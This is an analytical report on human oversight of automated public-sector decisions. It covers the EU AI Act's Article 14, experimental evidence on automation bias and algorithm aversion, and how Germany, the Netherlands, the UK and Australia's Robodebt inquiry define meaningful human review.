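People in the top-right case have the most protection, and those in the bottom-left have the least. Affelnet, which gave a French girl zero points for her school marks, may belong on the left of the table if it only adds up points under fixed rules. The AI Act would then not protect a pupil like her, and Article 22 would protect her only if she could show, as the Defender of Rights did, that no official had really taken part in the decision.

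### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system in one of the listed areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task or a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasons before the system goes into use and show them to the authorities on request.

This seems to invite the argument that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA, because almost any tool can be said to prepare a human decision. If a language model summarises Claire's payslips for an official and leaves out the word "arrears", the model has made no recommendation, but an official who reads only the summary will probably refuse her claim.

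However, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their economic situation, health or reliability, so credit and fraud scores remain high-risk if their use is on the list. The Act has good reason to exempt some tools, because otherwise software that only sorted incoming letters by date could need a risk management system and a trained overseer.

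These replies are convincing for scores but less so for summaries, because a provider can plausibly claim that its software condenses documents without evaluating anyone. The Commission could deal with this by treating a summary as preparatory only if the official also reads the original documents. It can remove an exemption, and must do so if there is reliable evidence that this is needed to protect people.

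### Who decides what "effective" means

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't define it. Much of the detail will come from technical standards, which the Commission has requested from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

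Private standards committees may settle questions that affect people's rights. Companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, which an association of benefit claimants usually can't afford to do. A standard that treated a confirmation button as sufficient oversight would weaken Article 14 without a parliamentary vote.

One argument for standards is that engineers need more detail than the word "effective" gives them, and legislators are poorly placed to specify how a stop button should work. Standards are also voluntary, and the Commission can adopt its own specifications in some circumstances. A court can still find that a system breaks the law even if the provider followed a standard.

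How much this matters depends on the question. Technical committees are well suited to deciding how a system should record overrides or display uncertainty. But they have no special authority to decide how many people may wrongly lose a benefit to save an office an hour of staff time. Elected bodies, or authorities answerable to them, should set such limits.

### Awareness without a duty of result

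The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't require overseers to resist it. A provider could add a warning to the screen, and the benefits office could give its staff an hour of training, without anyone checking whether the staff then noticed more mistakes. Experiments are needed to show whether awareness reduces the bias at all.

The Act's accuracy rules have the same weakness. The provider must state how accurate the system is, but nobody has to state how accurate officials are when they use it. Suppose the system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims, and officials in one office catch 45 of them while officials in another catch five. Both groups may have had the same training and the same stop button, and the system's published accuracy is 95 per cent in both offices.

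A fixed target would also have problems. An office often doesn't know the right answer to a claim, so it can't count the mistakes its staff have missed. Officials who had to reach a quota of corrections might start overturning sound decisions. The Act also requires more than awareness. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, providers must test their systems against measures they have set in advance, and deployers must monitor those systems in use.

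A regulator could reasonably conclude from these provisions that a provider must test its system together with the people who will oversee it. The EDPS says oversight is meaningful only if it improves decisions. But Article 14 doesn't state that condition, and no authority can enforce the article against a benefits office before December 2027.

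## Do people correct the machine's mistakes?

People who review a machine's decisions usually correct some of its mistakes and add some of their own. Review improves the results only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. In most experiments outside medicine, people have struggled to achieve that. The main exception is a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, whose staff often disregarded risk scores that a software fault had distorted.

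### How often an override has to be right

Suppose the same system again gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, but a different reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the correct results. She corrects 200 errors and adds 285, which leaves 585 errors instead of the original 500.

The break-even condition from the discussion of Huq can be rearranged to show how many correct results she can afford to overturn. Their share (*f*) must stay below a limit that depends on the share of errors she corrects (*c*) and the system's error rate (*e*):

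*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

Here the limit is 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 2.1 per cent. For other error rates it is:

| System's error rate | Errors corrected in 10,000 cases, if she finds 40% | Highest tolerable share of correct results overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 10% |
| 10% | 400 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 200 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of a system's errors and overturns 3 per cent of its correct results is useful when the system gets one case in ten wrong. In 10,000 cases, she corrects 400 errors and adds 270. If the supplier halves the error rate and she reviews in the same way, she corrects 200 errors and adds 285, leaving more errors than the system would have made alone.

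For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of all overrides must be right. The reviewer in the example made 485 overrides, and only 41 per cent of them were right.

The conclusion can change if some errors matter more than others. If correcting one of the machine's errors did 1.5 times as much good as changing a correct result to a wrong one did harm, her 200 corrections would outweigh the 285 new errors. A benefits office that gives this extra weight to correcting wrongful refusals would do better to have her check mainly refusals.

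### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, according to the summary of earlier research in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Pilots in highly automated cockpits, for instance, may rely on the automated cues and stop looking for information themselves. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, an official sees the word "arrears" on Claire's payslip but still confirms the refusal of her housing benefit.

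Anchoring on the machine's figure can mislead even an official who takes the payslips seriously. Suppose the screen shows Claire's regular income as 2,300 euros a month. An official who sees that figure and then reads her payslips may settle on 2,000, although he would have arrived at 1,500 from the payslips alone.

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the result. In other experiments, people preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate.

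Automation bias lowers the share of errors that a reviewer corrects, while algorithm aversion raises the share of correct results that she overturns. Telling staff to be more sceptical may not help, because a more sceptical reviewer is likely to overturn more correct results as well as more errors.

Whether people defer to a machine or dismiss its advice seems to depend partly on the task. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as a fault in a machine or a disease. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts of what people will do, such as how students will perform or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Such forecasts cannot always be right, so anyone who uses them will see some fail. A benefits office does both kinds of work, so the same official might accept a wrong income figure without question and then dismiss a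 fairly good fraud score.

### Predicting what defendants will do

Many experiments on public decisions use risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. In the usual task, a participant reads about a defendant, predicts what will happen if a court releases the person, sees the algorithm's prediction and may then revise the first answer. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers (2022)* used this sequence in one group and compared that group with others, including one that received no advice.

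*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports findings from several experiments on risk scores by Ben Green and Chen, and from similar studies. Algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate. But people were poor at judging how accurate a particular prediction was, and they were typically wrong to depart from the algorithm when they did. They also showed racial bias in how they used the advice.

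These results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Suppose that people working alone predict 60 outcomes in 100 correctly, the algorithm predicts 70, and people who see its advice predict 66. People with the advice do better than people working alone, but worse than the algorithm alone. The first comparison matters to an agency that wants to help its staff decide. The second matters for a law that adds a person to protect the public from a machine's errors, and the experimental results on that comparison are discouraging.

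An algorithm can also change how people weigh the considerations in a decision. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh the risk of release against other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty. In simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public all gave risk more weight when they saw a risk score. Green writes that people do this without realising it. This can happen even when every prediction is correct, so a reviewer who looks only for wrong predictions will not notice it.

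An obvious weakness of these experiments is that little depends on the answers. Participants in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* spent about 20 minutes on the exercise and earned an average bonus of $2.31. A judge has more training and information, and the decision affects a real person in the courtroom.

However, the records of American courts are not much more encouraging. In several jurisdictions, judges have often detained defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Judges have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky by Alex Albright, who found two reasons the racial gap widened after courts adopted a risk tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

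A judge who overrides a score may know something it leaves out, so the override isn't necessarily a mistake. But it is hard to see why such facts would so often count against Black defendants in particular. The American probation officers described earlier also made predictions worse with their overrides, so the pattern is not limited to amateurs.

### What 41 policies take for granted

Governments have nevertheless written human oversight into many rules. Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend it for public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk tools for criminal justice and child welfare.

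Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Green objects that these rules often don't apply, because most high-stakes public decisions already involve a person, and that where they do apply, an agency can avoid them by adding someone to approve the results.

Another 14 rely on the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, defended its family screening tool partly by arguing that supervisors had full discretion over the decisions. Green thinks such discretion generally does little good because of how people use it.

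The last seven documents ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining the word. They suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that overseers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the system, but that this hasn't improved results, and that evidence for the other two is weak. The EDPS's later criterion, whether oversight improves decisions, can at least be tested in experiments.

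Facial recognition shows that people with the formal power to overrule a machine may still not correct its mistakes. During trials in London, police officers could reject the matches that a live system suggested, but they judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong. The city's police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. With an error rate that high, it makes little sense to treat officers' vigilance as the main safeguard.

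Green concludes from cases like this that if officials often need to override an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He finds the opposite problem in *Loomis*, where the court allowed a risk score on condition that it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useless unless it sometimes changes sentences, and if it does, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's promise not to rely on it.

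This is a strong criticism of laws that only require a person to be involved, but it has two limits. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so his argument does not apply to people who test a system across thousands of cases. He also accepts that better methods might improve human control over individual cases, and says that how much they could improve it is an open empirical question.

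### Explanations, training and accountability

In the studies Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, though lawmakers often hope they will help people catch more errors. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one study found this even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Greater transparency about the model also made people less able to detect and correct its errors.

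One possible reason is that an explanation makes a result look carefully considered. An official who reads "refused because March income exceeded the limit" learns which rule the system applied to Claire, but not that the March figure includes back pay. The explanation may even make him less likely to open the payslip.

There is still good reason to explain decisions to the people they affect, because an explanation is most useful to someone who already knows the missing fact. Claire knows about her arrears, so she can see from the same sentence exactly what to dispute.

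Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias, but the bias persists even after people have had training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The AI Act's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of the bias may therefore not be enough, because people can know about a bias and still act on it.

The evidence on accountability is more encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they were socially accountable for their decisions, and more when tasks were complex or they were under time pressure. An office that holds its staff accountable but gives them five minutes a file may therefore lose much of the benefit.

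It also matters who is held responsible for which failures. After the Detroit arrest, the police chief and all three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the human operators. The investigators had done poor work, but other people had chosen a system that was nearly always wrong, and disciplining the investigators gave those people no reason to reconsider their choice.

### An adviser that prefers men

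The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist an AI system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment, conducted in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

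The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as job or loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly, and those in banking earned more if the borrower had returned more money.

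About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected each applicant's grade.

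The warning did not make people more wary. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the two applicants' grades differed by two points, participants chose the one with the higher grade only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

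Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the advice still affected who got chosen. Without AI, participants on average favoured women, although 51 per cent said they preferred men. This bias against men disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI, where choices also moved against Italians.

People can resist the AI and still pass on its prejudice, because a weak influence can have a large effect if it always works in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 employers each choose between a man and a woman equally suited to a job, and an AI raises the man's chances from 50 to 55 per cent. Most employers would have made the same choice without it, but men would get 550 jobs and women 450.

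This result adds to the doubts about judging oversight by approval rates. People often rejected the AI's advice, but discrimination still occurred because they weren't rejecting it for the right reasons.

The experiment paid participants for performance and not for fairness, so those who followed the generic AI were doing what the payments encouraged. This may have made it a harsher test than real life, though employers and banks also reward performance. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

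The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), summarizing the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. An employer therefore can't make a discriminatory system acceptable by having a recruiter confirm its choices. This doesn't show that the AI Act is inadequate, because human oversight, required by Article 14, is only one of its requirements.

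Prejudice can also affect which advice people follow. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Gaudeul and colleagues build on, gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Their first experiment found no automation bias. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

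An average could easily hide this kind of selective agreement. A reviewer might correct half of the errors that harm the majority but only a fifth of those that harm a minority. If two-thirds of the errors harm the majority, she corrects 40 per cent overall, the same share as the reviewer in the first example. An audit that measured only the overall rate would not reveal that she protects the minority much less than the majority.

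### The screeners who caught the errors

Evidence from trained staff making real decisions in Allegheny County suggests the opposite. People call the county's hotline to report that a child may be abused or neglected. A call worker, or screener, then decides whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used the county's records to give most cases a risk score from 1 to 20.

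If the tool predicts a very high risk that the authorities will remove a child from home, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A screener can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of its inputs, sometimes recording a zero where a family had a relevant history. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have shown screeners false scores about real children on purpose. Because the county was open about the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and see what screeners had done when the displayed score was wrong. They studied 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

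The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the others. They investigated 71 per cent of the cases that the tool should have labelled mandatory, up from 58 per cent before.

The screeners also noticed many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of the cases whose true score was higher for investigation, against about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigators who visited these families then opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and 15 per cent of the others. The investigators' decisions are also human judgements, but they suggest that the screeners had noticed real problems.

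Screeners had more difficulty with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The lower rate suggests that they noticed some of the mistakes. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides. Screeners may also have thought it worse to miss a child in danger than to visit a family unnecessarily.

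The researchers found no sign that the tool, unlike the bail tools, had widened racial differences. The share of cases investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the screeners did so well, but they suggest likely reasons. The screeners heard the call itself and could open the family's records, which still held the correct history. They had time to read those records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave them only a score. If it had listed the facts behind the score, the screeners might have spotted the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the list and stopped reading the original records.

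The study shows that people can catch errors of calculation. It provides less evidence about errors of prediction, because the researchers compared the displayed score with the score the tool should have shown, not with the child's actual risk. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, and the screeners may have been no better than Green and Chen's participants at recognising such errors.

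### Where a second look helps

The Allegheny findings fit the earlier contrast between the nurse who sees that a foot is missing and the probation officer who senses that an offender has changed. People help most when the machine has a fact wrong and they can look it up, and least when they have the same information as the machine and make their own forecast.

Green argues that judging the quality of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and that overseers therefore have an impossible task. This is persuasive for forecasts, but a screener can notice some errors without judging a forecast, such as when the software counted no earlier reports and the file contains three.

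Even a careful reviewer can do little without independent information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) instead blamed human analysts who missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. On either account, people who checked the target against outdated information would have had little reason to object.

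Correcting a machine's mistakes also requires skill, which automation can gradually remove. Allegheny's first screeners knew how to read a family's records because they had once worked without a score. Screeners who start today have always had one, so we can't assume they would catch the same errors. The Polish colonoscopy study raises a similar concern about doctors.

People also need to learn whether their overrides were right, as the European recruiters and bankers pointed out. A screener who sends an investigator to a family can later find out what the investigator saw. If she decides against a visit, she may never hear of the family again. Similarly, a recruiter doesn't see how a rejected candidate would have performed. Experience may therefore teach people a good deal about when they were wrong to investigate or hire someone, but almost nothing about when they were wrong not to.

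Finally, it helps if people review the kinds of cases that the machine often gets wrong. Suppose the office in the first example can identify 1,000 difficult cases that contain 300 of the system's 500 errors. If the same reviewer checks only these, with the same skill, she corrects 120 errors and wrongly changes 21 correct results, so the number of errors falls from 500 to 401. When she checked all 10,000 cases, it rose to 585.

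These experiments all concern scores, grades or simple recommendations, and most date from before public bodies began using language models. Direct evidence is still limited even for established uses of AI. Researchers including Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers wrote in March 2026 that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions "remain scarce".

The older results give some reason to expect that language models will be harder to oversee. If a summary leaves out Claire's arrears, the official can easily make an error of omission, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The problem is worse when an AI agent handles the whole claim. It might open the file, query the payroll database, apply the rules and draft the refusal, and a mistake at any step could still produce a letter that reads well. Checking each step might take the official longer than deciding the claim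 herself.

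## How do public bodies in other countries define the requirement?

Public bodies in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia all want people to have real influence over automated decisions, but they define the requirement differently. Germany's advisers consider how much harm a system could do and how much freedom it leaves people. The Dutch and British data protection regulators focus on what a reviewer must do for a decision not to count as fully automated. An Australian royal commission investigated a debt scheme that had removed officials from the decision, and it mainly recommended better laws, audits and appeals.

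### Germany: how much room a system leaves

The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to propose ethical guidelines for data and algorithms. In its opinion, the Data Ethics Commission (2019) distinguishes three kinds of decision:

- **Algorithm-based:** a person decides with the help of information that an algorithm has calculated. In Claire's housing benefit case, an official might see the program's income figure and compare it with her payslips.
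- **Algorithm-driven:** a person still decides, but the output shapes the decision so strongly that it restricts their real ability to choose. An official who sees the word "refuse" and has one minute for each file may be in this position.
- **Algorithm-determined:** the output takes effect automatically, and nobody decides the individual case.

French law has no separate category for algorithm-driven decisions and would class most of them as partially automated. The German category describes many reviewers in the experiments better, because they had some influence over the decision but the machine's answer affected how they used it. However, an office can't identify an algorithm-driven decision from its procedure manual. It has to study how its staff behave, and the findings may change when their workload doubles.

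The Commission also ranks systems by "criticality", meaning their potential for harm. It considers both how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as transparency duties, a published risk assessment and later checks |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Further measures, such as official approval before use |
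| 4 | Serious | Further measures, such as a live connection that lets supervisors monitor the system constantly |
| 5 | Unacceptable | A complete or partial ban |

The CNIL's 2017 report also used a task's impact to judge how sensitive it was to automate, but unlike the German scale, it did not attach duties to each degree of sensitivity. Most of the German duties involve outside supervisors rather than the official handling the case. This is sensible, since an official under pressure to agree with a system is poorly placed to protect people from it. The EU's AI Act also ranks systems by risk and bans some uses.

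German law is stricter than French law in one respect. Under the general Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Social security law, however, allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Both laws require the authority to consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automated process would miss. If Claire wrote "this was back pay" on her form, a German office could not ignore it just because its software had no field for back pay.

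### Who is the author of a decision?

The German Ethics Council, an advisory body similar to France's CCNE, published the opinion *Mensch und Maschine* in March 2023. The Council's English page on the opinion, *Humans and Machines* (2023), presents the main ethical question as whether AI expands or diminishes "human authorship" and the conditions for responsible action. Roughly, people have authorship of their actions if they act for their own reasons and can answer for the result. The Council applies the question to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

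The same software can have opposite effects on authorship. If a program adds up payslips and gives an official an extra hour a day to telephone claimants, she can make better-founded decisions. If her manager uses that hour to give her twice as many files, she may end up confirming results she hasn't considered. A system that makes the official's work easier may also make it harder for Claire to explain herself. The German Ethics Council therefore stresses in its press release that the assessment depends on the context, the application and the people concerned (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023).

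In public administration, the Council looked at social services and crime prevention, including predictive policing. It wanted people to have effective rights to inspect and object to automated decisions. It also called for measures against automation bias, even where software only supports an official's decision, and suggested examining whether officials should have to justify following a recommendation rather than departing from it.

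This proposal would reverse the incentive to agree, which Maxwell criticised, but it could create a lot of work. If an official agrees with the system in 970 of 1,000 cases, she would have to write 970 justifications instead of 30, and might soon start pasting in the same sentence. Requiring reasons only for refusals, or for a random sample of agreements, would keep some of the benefit with less writing.

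Asking about authorship is useful when designing a job, but it gives a court or inspector no threshold to apply. Neither German body could impose its recommendations, and the Data Ethics Commission's work ended with its report. Germany's detailed duties on high-risk systems will come from the AI Act, so the postponement of July 2026 applies there too.

### The Netherlands: human checks that did not help

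The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit. For more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. A family could lose its benefit for the whole year because a signature was missing or the parents had not paid all of their own contribution. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From 2013 to 2019, the authority used a learning system to score applications for the risk of error, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International investigated the system in 2021 and found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could not tell when nationality had raised a score, so they had no reason to correct for it.

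Better information would not have solved the whole problem, because the repayment rule was also flawed. Suppose a family received 12,000 euros in childcare benefit but could not prove it had paid the last 300 euros of its own contribution. An official who checked every receipt would have confirmed the shortfall and, under the authority's strict reading of the law, demanded the full 12,000 euros back. More thorough checks might even have found more families to punish. The highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until October 2019, so an appeal didn't reliably protect parents either.

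The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), seems alert to this danger. The consultation draft of its guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns that detailed questions about human review can distract from a decision that is itself unethical. The final guidance, published in July 2025, covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to the AP's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

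The draft explains what can go wrong in each area. Reviewers need access to facts that the algorithm lacks. For instance, software may treat an empty address field as suspicious even though the person has a protected address. If reviewers are not free to decide which facts are relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

The way a screen displays information can also influence staff. A red risk score may suggest guilt, and an alphabetical list of places may lead staff to investigate more people from Amsterdam than from Zoetermeer. The work process can discourage staff from disagreeing with the system even where the rules allow it. Staff at Polish employment offices rarely corrected a profiling system because it recorded every change and a trainer had warned that they would have to explain themselves.

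On governance, the AP suggests inserting deliberate errors into the work to see whether reviewers notice. It also suggests adding the cases of randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious. If no one person understands both the subject and the algorithm, a team can share the review.

The AP sets no minimum time per file and says that its draft is not a checklist. Organisations as different as a hospital and a lender can therefore adapt the advice to their work, but it is hard to establish that an organisation has failed to meet the standard. The AP has applied the standard in its dealings with the tax authority.

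### A hundred selection tools at the tax authority

In 2025, the Dutch tax authority told the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), about the tools it uses to select tax returns and taxpayers for closer attention. The AP published its findings in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter. The tax authority was using more than 100 tools, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent, and it didn't know whether there was any for the rest.

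The AP told the tax authority to assess whether each intervention was meaningful, and did not treat the presence of a person as sufficient. It was also concerned about the tools. Staff had based the selection criteria for more than half of them on general experience, or had not recorded where the criteria came from. Fewer than one in ten tools had been through a data protection impact assessment, and only a very small number had been tested for bias. These gaps are serious after the childcare scandal, because a reviewer who sees only the selected files can't tell whether the selection is fair.

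The letter also helps with the question that the SCHUFA judgment left open about scores that only choose whom to inspect. The AP holds that public bodies may select people automatically without a specific law if they meet these conditions:

- They have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- They check for discrimination regularly.
- Any significant effects begin only after meaningful human intervention.
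- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- People can find out enough about the selection.

In the AP's view, a light, routine check does not normally affect someone significantly. The effect is more serious if the system selects the same person year after year, or if the authority shares the risk label with other agencies. By this reasoning, the French family benefit offices' score would need a stronger legal basis if it repeatedly exposed the same claimants to intrusive inspections. French regulators don't have to follow the AP's view, however.

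The AP asked the tax authority for a plan by 1 December 2025 and intended to respond early in 2026. It has also drafted guidelines on explaining automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the guidelines distinguish general explanations of a process from specific ones.

### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's ban on most fully automated decisions when it left the EU, but Parliament has since relaxed it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

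An organisation that makes a significant decision automatically must now inform the person, let her comment on and contest the decision, and give her access to human intervention. Under a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records, organisations may use the data for a fully automated decision only with the person's explicit consent, or under a limited exception for contracts or legal authority that also requires a substantial public interest.

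Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act does not define "meaningful" any further. With Parliament's approval, a minister may make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A minister could use this power to decide whether a quick click on a confirmation button counts.

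In the UK, most of the detail currently comes from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), says reviewers should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. The review must take place before the organisation applies the decision, and designing the system or entering the data does not count as review.

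The ICO wants this involvement in every decision and considers spot checks insufficient. If Claire's benefits office refused 20,000 claims and officials reviewed one in ten, the ICO would still classify the other 18,000 decisions as solely automated. In France, Huttner likewise recommends classifying each decision separately. British law doesn't forbid the office to work this way, but the office must offer the legal safeguards to the 18,000 people whose files nobody reviewed.

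The draft may also exclude some simple systems. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a rule set by a person does not make its own decision. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and uses a machine to reject the others. Yet the ICO lists determining tax liabilities among the decisions with legal effects, so it is unclear whether the draft would treat a tax calculation under fixed rules as a fully automated decision, as French law does.

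In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO uses "human involvement" for a person's part before the decision and "human intervention" for a review afterwards. The Dutch regulator uses "intervention" for both. The British distinction is useful because involvement determines whether the safeguards apply, while intervention is one of the safeguards.

The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as entirely automated if a person has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. An officer who could intervene but never does would meet this test, although the ICO would call the same behaviour in a benefits office a token gesture. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

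The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026 and a statutory code of practice after that.

### Australia: the scheme without officials

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Officials had previously treated mismatches in these records only as a reason to look more closely. Each year they checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for relevant information. Robodebt left much of this work to the recipients, who had to explain old discrepancies, usually online. If they didn't respond or couldn't find their payslips, the system could divide their annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a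 debt from the result.

Robodebt treated people's average income over a year as what they had earned in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging would make it look as if she earned 500 dollars every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150, her calculated overpayment would be 175 dollars a fortnight, and she would receive a demand for 2,275 dollars that she doesn't owe. Claire's office made a different error, mistaking one unusual month for her normal income.

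In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that removing the human element had been a key factor in the harm. It found that the system had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). An official could have phoned the student's employer and found out when she stopped work.

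But restoring the official would have helped only if she could reject the average. If she had worked out the same average by hand, the debt would still have been unlawful. Some people who could overturn debts did object. Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed the rulings nor stopped the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Control over individual cases helped a few claimants, but nobody used the rulings to correct the system.

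Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address this failure. The benefits agency should identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and alert senior officials to them, and the tribunal should publish important decisions. Managers should consult front-line staff about new programmes, respond to their feedback and do some front-line work themselves.

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. It also said agencies should explain their systems in plain language, publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and give people a clear route to review, but it did not recommend that an official make every decision.

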